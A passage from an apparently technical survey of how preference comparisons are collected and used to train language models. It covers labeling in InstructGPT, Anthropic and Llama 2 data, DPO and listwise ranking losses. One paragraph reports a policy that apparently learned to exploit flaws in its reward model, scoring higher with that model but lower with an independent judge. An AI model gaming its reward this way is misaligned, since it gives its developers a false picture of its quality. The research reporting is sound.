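$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}.$$

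This is Luce's rule for a menu of four. The choice settles three of the six pairs, since the winner beats each of the other options, but it leaves the order of those three options unknown.

The style tasks needed only about 5,000 of these choices, but the team collected 60,000 for summaries. It told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copying sentences from the source is an easy way to be accurate. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Annotators still preferred its summaries to those written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the annotators had not judged the kind of quality the researchers wanted, possibly because they could quickly confirm that a summary was accurate by checking for copied text.

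Annotators and researchers often disagreed. On Reddit summaries, a researcher and an annotator picked the same completion 38% of the time, while two researchers did so 61% of the time. The rate expected by chance was 25%.

### Better labels for summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit summaries and took more care over the labels. They collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same post. They wrote that their approach to reward modeling came from learning to rank, which had been applied to search results using both explicit judgments and clicks. They justified using comparisons instead of rating scales by citing ACUTE-EVAL, where comparisons had only a modest advantage in experiments with chatbots.

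"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) uses the logistic pairwise loss from search ranking to train its reward model. This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The researchers therefore set the zero point themselves, shifting all the scores so that the summaries written by the Reddit posters averaged zero.

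The researchers again used human annotators, whom they trained, answering their questions in a shared chat room and dismissing those who performed worst. Before seeing the post, annotators read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. They then used a nine-point scale to rate how confident they were that one summary was better, but training used only which summary they preferred.

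On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The margins of error are 2 and 4 points, respectively, so these rates may not really differ. Researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% on the easiest. After discussion, they agreed about 95% of the time.

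Taking the majority of three annotators' labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per pair, because the same amount of labeling then covered more pairs.

Discarding doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators entered with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was better than leaving them out. Excluding annotators who often disagreed with the researchers did not help either.

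Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a similar pattern in the same data. They took pairs that several annotators had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 each: the pairs with the most agreement, the pairs with the least, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. The reward model trained on the spread was the most accurate on separate test pairs, and the one trained on the least agreement was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that annotators agree most when one summary is obviously bad, and that a model learns little from such easy cases. The study is small, but it fits the earlier result that close calls are worth keeping as part of a mixture.

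### InstructGPT and ranked lists

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used comparisons to train InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows many kinds of instructions, not just requests for summaries. A team of about 40 contractors saw four to nine completions for each prompt. They rated each completion from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. The reward model learned from the rankings.

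A ranking of $K$ completions gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four completions give 6 pairs and nine give 36. An annotator ranking four completions reads only those four, but would have to read 12 to judge six pairs separately.

The six pairs from a ranking of four completions contain less information than six separate judgments could. Four completions have $4! = 24$ possible orders, so a ranking without ties contains at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits. Six separate yes-or-no answers have 64 possible combinations, so they can contain 6 bits. The other 40 combinations are circular, so no ranking can produce them. The gap is wider with nine completions, whose 36 pairs contain at most 18.5 bits.

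This overlap caused a problem in training. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Each of nine completions appears in eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled data adjusts the model to the same text eight times. The researchers' solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and use them in a single update, with the loss

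$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

The model then processes each completion once and uses the resulting score in every pair that includes that completion. Nine completions therefore take nine passes through the model, instead of the 72 needed to process their 36 pairs separately. Accuracy on new comparisons also improved substantially.

Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt equal weight. Without this division, a prompt with nine completions would count six times as much as one with four, the same imbalance that affects search queries with many results. Unlike the Plackett–Luce model, the formula still treats the pairs from one ranking as independent judgments.

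The reward model's training data covered 33,207 prompts. These gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties, depending on how many completions each prompt had. Annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

### Comparisons inside a conversation

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, collected comparisons during live conversations. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two possible replies from the model and chose one, and the conversation continued with that reply. The prompt in each record is therefore the whole conversation so far, including any replies the crowdworker chose earlier. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

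In one task, the crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. To train a model to be harmless, these red-teaming labels have to be reversed, so that the chosen reply counts as the worse one. The chosen reply also continued the conversation, so helpful conversations tended to get better while red-teaming conversations got worse. As a result, the red-teaming data had few examples of a conversation becoming harmless again. Bai and colleagues think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to continue conversations with the better reply.

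They gathered the data in three stages.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and updated about weekly | 22,000 | None |

Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers by how well they wrote to the model, not by how often they agreed with the researchers, and later found that agreement was only about 63%.

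Agreement rates from these projects are hard to compare because labelers choosing at random would agree less often with four completions than with two. The last column of this table shows where each rate falls between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

| Project | Who agreed | Agreement | Chance | Share of the way to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 48% |
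| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researcher and annotator | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and annotator | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two annotators | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and annotator | 63% | 50% | 26% |

Researchers agreed with one another about as often in 2020 as in 2019. Agreement between researchers and annotators rose much more, which suggests that the training and feedback in the 2020 project worked. The comparison is rough because the projects used different models and tasks, and similar completions are harder to tell apart.

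### Choosing prompts and completions

Producing a triplet takes a series of decisions, each of which leaves out some information. Two projects from 2023 made different decisions from earlier projects. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its open chat model on more than 1.4 million new human comparisons. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced human annotators with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

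| Project | Source of prompts | Completions judged together | What the annotator entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit posts | 2 | Preference on a nine-point scale |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Customers and annotators | 4 to 9 | Ratings, then a ranking with ties |
| Bai and colleagues | Annotators | 2 | Preference with a strength |
| *Llama 2* | Annotators | 2 | Choice with one of four strengths |
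| Cui and colleagues | Six public datasets | 4 | Ratings from 1 to 5 on four qualities |

The first decision is where to get prompts. About 80% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from customers who were trying out earlier versions. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 from any one customer and removed prompts that began with the same long passage. Real requests show what people want from a model, but the annotator has to guess what the customer meant, and the triplet doesn't record that guess. At Meta, the annotators wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they meant.

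Meta's team asked annotators for only one comparison per prompt, mainly to cover a greater variety of prompts. Ranking nine completions produces many more pairs, but they all come from the same prompt.

The developers then need completions to compare. An annotator can judge only completions that someone has sampled, just as a search engine can rank only the pages it has retrieved. If two completions are nearly identical, the label will be nearly random. Meta's team therefore sampled the two completions from different versions of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Stiennon and colleagues used a broad mixture of pairs. About 44% of their reward model's training pairs included the Reddit poster's own summary, and about 41% compared two samples from the same policy.

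For each prompt, Cui and colleagues chose four models at random from a pool of 17. If strong models all wrote in one style and weak ones in another, a reward model could learn to recognize style instead of quality. To prevent this, they included stronger and weaker models from the same family, whose completions are similar in style but differ in quality. The finished triplet usually doesn't identify which model wrote each completion.

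Completions also go out of date. As Meta's policy improved, it produced text unlike that in the older comparisons, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar text, so the team collected new comparisons every week using the latest versions of the model. Christiano and colleagues had run into the same problem with Pong.

### Order and instructions

Annotators may favor whichever completion they see first, much as Google's users trusted the top result. Suppose two models are equally good and annotators pick the first completion 60% of the time. If one model's completions always come first, that model will seem to lead by $\ln(60/40) = 0.41$ on the Bradley–Terry scale. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise, because each model then benefits from it half the time. Ziegler and colleagues did this when they compared their trained models. A triplet doesn't include the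 order, so nobody can check for the bias later unless the developers stored the order separately.

The instructions tell annotators what "better" means, so changing them can reverse a label. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. If a prompt asks for advice on a medicine, a full answer with a false detail could beat a shorter, entirely correct answer under the training instructions and lose to it under the evaluation instructions. The triplet records which completion won, but not which instructions the annotator followed.

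Meta's team collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, with different guidelines for each, and trained two reward models. It also removed safety comparisons in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe completion to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer safer completions.

### Ties and strength of preference

Many pairs have no clear winner, and developers have handled them in different ways. Christiano and colleagues kept ties and split the label evenly between the two options. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark ties, then dropped them before training. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison marked with the weakest available preference. Meta's annotators had to choose a winner, but could mark it as only "negligibly better" or say they were unsure.

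Dropping ties removes noisy labels, but the reward model then gets no direct signal to give equal scores to completions that are about equally good. Adding ties made almost no difference to RankNet, so dropping them may matter little in practice, but that test used artificial data.

Developers usually discard the strength of a preference, as they do ties, so triplets from strong and weak preferences look the same. In Meta's results, the helpfulness reward model scored the annotators' preferred completion higher in 81% of the helpfulness comparisons marked "significantly better", 68% of those marked "better", 61% of those marked "slightly better", and 55% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure, which is not far above chance.

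To use the strengths in training, Meta's team subtracted a margin $m$ from the winner's lead:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big).$$

The margin is larger when the annotator reported a stronger preference. A lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 without a margin and 1.31 with $m = 3$, and the margin makes the gradient that widens the lead about six times as large. The hinge loss in the ranking SVM also sets a minimum lead, but it is the same for every pair.

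Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chances that A wins and that B wins add up to 1, but a positive margin makes the total less than 1. With a margin of 1 and equal scores, the formula gives each a 27% chance, leaving 46% unaccounted for. In Rao and Kupper's model, which has the same formula for a win, the remainder is the chance of a tie. Annotators at Meta had to pick a winner, so the margin is better understood as a way to spread out the scores than as a description of how people choose.

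Meta's team found that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with a clear difference. But according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the team behind Llama 3 removed the margin because it helped less as they scaled up. Ratings of preference strength may also be less reliable than the choices themselves, as Carterette and colleagues found in search.

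### Pairs made from ratings and votes

In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated completions to 63,967 prompts for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues gave it written standards for each rating and asked it to explain its ratings. They showed it all four completions to a prompt at once, hoping to make the ratings more consistent. The ratings are therefore partly comparative, even though each applies to a single completion.

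GPT-4 may have rated the completions better because it saw them together. It also gave each completion a separate overall rating. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the joint ratings and another on the separate ones, adding the same human comparisons to both. The two models were about equally accurate on three human-labeled datasets, but on a fourth the model trained on joint ratings was 65% accurate and the other 62%. The joint ratings also scored four aspects of quality instead of giving one overall score, so it is unclear which feature made the difference.

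Four completions form six pairs. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that a widely used version of the dataset keeps only one pair, made up of the top-scoring completion and a random choice from the other three.

| Completion | Score | Role in the triplet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.75 | Winner |
| B | 4.50 | Loser with probability 1/3 |
| C | 3.25 | Loser with probability 1/3 |
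| D | 2.00 | Loser with probability 1/3 |

The triplet doesn't record whether the win was narrow, as it would be against B, or easy, as it would be against D. It also omits the order of B, C and D, the separate ratings for truthfulness and the other qualities, and GPT-4's written explanations. However, choosing the loser at random gives the dataset a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

Votes can also supply the labels, as in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which pairs comments on the same Reddit post and uses their vote counts to infer which one readers preferred. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so a comment counts as the winner only if it got more votes without having been visible for longer, as *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains. Joachims's method of learning from clicks is similar in that nobody has to compare the two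 items deliberately, and a rule corrects for one item having been more likely to be seen.

### AI annotators and reused labels

AI annotators remove the main limit on the size of a dataset, which is the cost of human time. UltraFeedback provides 340,025 pairs if one uses all the completions, nearly three times as many as Anthropic's helpfulness data. The labels reflect human preferences to some extent. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted people's choices with an average accuracy of 67% on four human-labeled datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised this to 71%. One weakness is that GPT-4 was among the 17 models in the pool, so it sometimes rated its own completions.

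Developers can also build a dataset without collecting new labels. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes selecting and filtering existing preference pairs to keep those that most improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering a single dataset by the annotators' confidence and agreement generally did harm, but a collection drawn from many sources can contain labels that follow inconsistent standards.

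Old comparisons stay in use for years. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses Anthropic's 2022 conversations in its experiments. These conversations are convenient for comparing training methods because many researchers have used them. They are less suitable for training a current model because they compare replies from much older models and contain no judgments of the new model's text. Christiano and colleagues found a similar drawback in 2017.

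## 2023 to 2025: Training language models with ranking losses

The language-model projects described so far used a ranking loss only to train the reward model, and trained the policy by reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same loss can train the policy itself. Other researchers then tried replacing that loss with most of the losses from search ranking. They also found that policies trained on preferences often give the losing completion a higher probability than the winning one.

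### How DPO gets a score from a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy can drift toward strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers limit this with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the policy as it was before preference training. For each prompt, they maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

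The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each completion's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ exactly, because the sum covers every possible completion. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

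$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

An invented prompt with only three possible completions and $\beta = 1$ shows why the unknown term does no harm.

| Completion | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy's probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |

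Each log ratio is below its reward by the same amount, $\log Z(x) = 1.03$, so the gaps between log ratios equal the gaps between rewards. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the reward gap between two completions to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. It would not cancel between completions to different prompts, since each prompt has its own $Z(x)$.

The policy's score for a completion can then be

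$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

and the DPO loss is the usual pairwise loss with this score in place of the reward, $-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this substitution loses nothing important. Under mild assumptions, it can represent any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, and that amount changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

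### One triplet in DPO

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose after some training the log ratio is +2 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The winner is then 7.4 times as probable as under the reference, and the loser 0.37 times as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scores are 0.2 and −0.1, which gives a margin of 0.3 and a loss of $-\log \sigma(0.3) = 0.55$.

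The gradient raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(s_l - s_w)$. This is RankNet's gradient multiplied by $\beta$. In the example, $\sigma(s_l - s_w)$ has fallen from 0.50 at the start to 0.43, and it would rise toward 1 if the loser's score were far ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left out the weight.

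The loss depends only on the margin, so log ratios of −1 and −4 would also give 0.55. Both completions would then be less probable than before training, and the lost probability would have gone to completions that no annotator had compared.

### DPO against reinforcement learning

Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO needs no new samples from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models on preferences, using policies with up to 6 billion parameters.

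On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). Chance agreement would be 50%.

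The evidence on dialogue is weaker because the only PPO model the researchers had for that task did no better than its base model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well or better, without generating 128 completions for each answer.

### The same losses under new names

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, also trained the policy directly, and their method can use comparisons that people made of another model's output. They report that it is competitive with PPO on Reddit summaries and much simpler to run. The version described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, uses a hinge loss on the log probabilities,

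$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the lead the winner must reach. A second term trains the policy to imitate good answers, which keeps it near its starting point.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced the log probabilities with DPO's log ratios, which made the second term unnecessary. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained with the original hinge loss scored higher with a reward model but lower with a separate AI judge, which suggests that it had learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. The normalized hinge loss and the logistic loss performed about equally well.

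*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) introduced PRO, which trains a language model on rankings of several completions. It contrasts the best completion with all the others, then the second best with those below it, and so on. The Plackett–Luce model breaks a ranking into the same series of choices.

Liu and colleagues brought these methods together in listwise preference optimization (LiPO). They scored each completion as DPO does, then applied standard ranking losses from search.

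| Loss from search | Completions per prompt | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss (RankNet) | 2 | DPO |
| Hinge loss (ranking SVM) | 2 | Normalized SLiC |
| ListMLE | 2 or more | List form of DPO; PRO |

The first two rows are exact. With two completions there is only one pair, so the sum over pairs in the search loss has a single term. The list form of DPO in the third row is also exact. $Z(x)$ cancels there too, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a Plackett–Luce probability. Rafailov and colleagues derived this form but did not test it.

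The list form of DPO matches PRO less closely because the two methods score completions differently. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* describes PRO as aligning the order of the completions' probabilities under the policy with people's ranking. The list form of DPO orders completions by their log ratios to the reference model.

### The lambda-weighted loss

Liu and colleagues objected that pairwise losses ignore where the two completions rank in the full list, and that nearly all existing methods use only the order of the labels, not their values. A loss that uses only the order treats lists with labels of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) the same, although the order of the second list is close to a guess.

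Their remedy, LiPO-λ, uses the weights from LambdaRank. For labels $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1, the loss is

$$\sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right| \cdot \log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the completion's current rank by the policy's score. The last factor is the DPO loss, so setting all the weights to 1 gives DPO on every pair in the list. If the policy's scores already put both lists in the right order, the weights are as follows (with logarithms to base 2).

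| Pair | Weight with labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Weight with labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.211 | 0.0036 |
| First and third | 0.490 | 0.0098 |
| Second and third | 0.053 | 0.0013 |

The clear-cut list has 40 to 60 times as much influence on training as the doubtful one. Within each list, pairs that include the top completion have more influence. However, the gains rise less steeply than in search, because they are nearly linear for labels between 0 and 1.

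### How the losses compared

Liu and colleagues tested seven losses on a policy with 770 million parameters. As described earlier, a ranking model with 11 billion parameters compared eight completions per prompt, and the labels came from the averaged comparisons. The pairwise losses used every pair of the eight completions. Google's PaLM 2 then judged how often the trained policy's output was better than the dataset text the policy had originally learned to imitate.

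| Loss | Family | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Pointwise | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Pointwise | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| ListNet | Listwise | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Hinge (normalized SLiC) | Pairwise | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Logistic (DPO) | Pairwise | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| ListMLE (list form of DPO) | Listwise | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Lambda-weighted (LiPO-λ) | Listwise | 68.3% | 47.9% |

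Each figure has a margin of error of about 1 point. LiPO-λ is clearly ahead on dialogue, but its lead of about 1 point on summaries could be due to chance. LiPO-λ also beat DPO by 1.5 to 2 points on both tasks when scored by the ranking model, but this isn't an independent test because the same model supplied the labels.

The ListMLE and ListNet losses both cover the whole list, but ListMLE did no better than DPO and ListNet did much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that ListNet's loss suits lists with only a few relevant items, such as click data, whereas most of a policy's own completions are plausible answers.

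Pointwise losses did poorly partly because squared error pulls each score toward its label, and no label is below 0. With the researchers' setting of $\beta = 0.05$, a completion with a label of 0.1, which lost nearly all its comparisons, would have to become 7 times as probable as under the reference model. One with a label of 0.5 would have to become 22,000 times as probable. Pairwise losses avoid these impossible targets because they depend only on the differences between scores. The experiment therefore shows that absolute targets fit badly with DPO's score. It doesn't show that the values of the labels are useless, since LiPO-λ uses them and performed best.

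Most of the methods, including DPO, improved when the lists had more than two completions, but only LiPO-λ gained reliably as the lists grew longer. Its results were worse when the researchers held either part of its weight, the gain or the rank factor, constant.

Human raters also preferred LiPO-λ. They saw one output each from LiPO-λ, DPO and the list form of DPO. For summaries, they chose LiPO-λ's output as the best 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and the list form's 16%, and the rest were ties. For dialogue, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. The raters' scores out of 5 differed much less, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67 for summaries.

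LiPO-λ's advantage looked smaller in two further tests. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, its lead over DPO on dialogue shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0, which is within the margin of error. When human rankings of three completions replaced the ranking model's labels, LiPO-λ won 27.1% of the time and DPO 25.5%, a difference of two or three prompts out of 155.

### Training on NDCG itself

LambdaRank's weights approximate the effect of a swap on DCG. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, instead built a smooth version of NDCG that gradient descent can optimize. Their method, DRPO, sorts completions by repeatedly comparing neighbors. When two neighbors have similar scores, it swaps them only partly, treating each as a blend of the two. Unlike ordinary NDCG, this version therefore changes slightly with any small change in the scores.

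Zhou and colleagues also ran the earlier methods with two small Qwen models on lists of eight completions from Anthropic's dialogue data. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' output was better than the preferred reply in the dataset.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 28% | 48% |
| DPO, all pairs | 34% | 56% |
| List form of DPO | 36% | 55% |
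| PRO | 28% | 38% |
| LiPO-λ | 36% | 63% |
| DRPO | 43% | 69% |

The margins of error are mostly between 2 and 7 points. As in LiPO's experiments, DPO improved with more pairs, and its list form was no better than using all the pairs. PRO did far worse than the list form of DPO on the larger model, so treating the two as the same method is misleading.

DRPO performed best, but it also changes the score, using the average log probability per token and adding a margin that depends on rank. When Zhou and colleagues restored DPO's score, the smaller model's win rate fell from 43% to 38%, which is within the margin of error of LiPO-λ's 36%. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, DRPO led LiPO-λ by about 1 point on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's.

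### Hard negatives and candidate lists

With the losses above, the policy learns from completions already in the dataset. Jin and colleagues borrowed another idea from search, where engineers often train the retriever on the reranker's output. Preference training is similar, with the policy as the retriever and the reward model as the reranker. In their method, LarPO, the policy generates ten completions for each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the policy trains on the best and worst. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

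A retriever learns little from a passage on an unrelated subject, so engineers look for hard negatives, which are wrong passages that resemble good ones. Jin and colleagues tested the equivalent on school mathematics problems, using DPO with a correct solution as the winner. They tried four kinds of loser:

- a random completion to an unrelated prompt
- a completion to a related prompt
- a wrong answer to the same prompt, sampled at a high temperature
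- a wrong answer to the same prompt, sampled at a lower temperature

The trained model became more accurate with each step down this list. At a lower temperature, the policy's samples are closer to the answers to which it assigns the highest probability, so the wrong ones are the mistakes it is most likely to make. In a separate test on general questions, lowering the temperature helped only up to a point, because the completions eventually became too similar.

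Longer candidate lists also helped, with diminishing returns. Keeping completions from earlier rounds raised one model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 67% to 73%. Its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers, rose only from 55% to 56%.

Jin and colleagues report average relative improvements of 38.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 13.7% on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions. The first figure matches the gain over SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log probability per token and needs no reference model. Most of that gain came from one of the two models they trained, as these AlpacaEval 2 win rates show.

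| Method | Mistral-Base, length-controlled | Mistral-Base, raw | Mistral-Instruct, length-controlled | Mistral-Instruct, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 26.8% | 24.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 18.9% | 16.7% | 20.4% | 24.8% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 34.8% |
| LarPO ("LambdaRank") | 34.9% | 37.2% | 32.9% | 38.9% |

LarPO gained 62% and 79% relative to SimPO on Mistral-Base, but only 2% and 12% on Mistral-Instruct. These gains don't isolate the effect of the ranking loss, because SimPO and DPO trained on fixed data, while LarPO generated new completions in every round. Iterative DPO also generated new completions, but only two per prompt, compared with LarPO's ten. The loss labeled "LambdaRank" is a plain sum of DPO losses over pairs, without lambda weights.

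A second experiment compared the losses more closely, using the same reward model and three rounds of training for each. The pairwise loss had the lowest length-controlled win rate on both models, at 41% on a Gemma model and 36% on a Mistral model. The highest win rates were 50% for ListMLE on Gemma and 40% for the "LambdaRank" loss on Mistral. But the pairwise loss again used only two completions per prompt, while the others used four, so the extra completions may explain some or all of the difference.

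The choice of reward model could matter more than the choice of loss. With a stronger reward model, the version of LarPO that sets one winner against several losers scored about 10 points higher on both Mistral models, reaching 41.5% and 43.0% (length-controlled). It then overtook the "LambdaRank" version, which had led with the weaker reward model.

### The best of five, or the top two

Ranking a full set of completions is laborious for annotators, and the order near the bottom may be unreliable. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) studied labels that give only the best completion in a set or the top few in order. They modeled these choices with Luce's rule and, separately, with a Mallows model. In the Mallows model, an item's chance of being chosen depends on how many items in the set rank above it, not on the size of the gaps between scores.

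The Mallows model gives the better of two completions the same chance of winning however far ahead it is. The gradient of the training loss that Tang and Feng derived from this model is largest when the two completions have nearly equal scores. If the completion labeled as better has a much lower score, the gradient is small, whereas in DPO it would be close to its maximum. This could make training less sensitive to wrong labels.

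Researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on sets of up to five completions, using a reward model to choose among them. GPT-4.1 mini judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical prompts.

| Training data | Choice model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | Bradley–Terry (DPO) | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
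| All pairs from a top two | Bradley–Terry (DPO) | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Best completion | Luce | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Top two | Luce | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| One pair | Mallows | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Best completion | Mallows | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Top two | Mallows | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

Much of the improvement came from changing the choice model rather than using longer lists. Replacing DPO's choice model with the Mallows model raised the raw win rate by 8.5 points with pairs alone, and going from pairs to a top two added another 4.3. Under Luce's rule, a top two was no better than a single best choice. The length-controlled win rates barely improved on DPO's, so some of the gain in raw win rate may reflect longer answers. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was higher than all of these, at 44.2%.

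Splitting a top-two ranking into all its pairs made DPO worse, although extra pairs had helped in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. The three projects used different models, data and ways of choosing pairs, so it isn't clear when splitting a list is harmless.

Longer rankings did not help much either. With five completions and the Mallows model, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 53.0% when ranking the top two, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the top four, which amounts to a full ranking. Results on Arena-Hard were almost the same for all three. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker completions is harder to judge and adds noise. They recommend small sets of completions and short rankings.

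### Do trained policies rank winners above losers?

All these methods use losses designed to put items in order, so one might expect the trained policy to give winners a higher probability than losers. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that this often isn't so. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of triplets for which

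$$\pi(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi(y_l \mid x).$$

On one dataset, four publicly available models trained with DPO or RLHF had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance. This is partly because preferred completions are often longer, and longer completions tend to have lower probabilities, since a completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. When completions were ranked by average log probability per token instead, accuracy was still only 53% to 54%.

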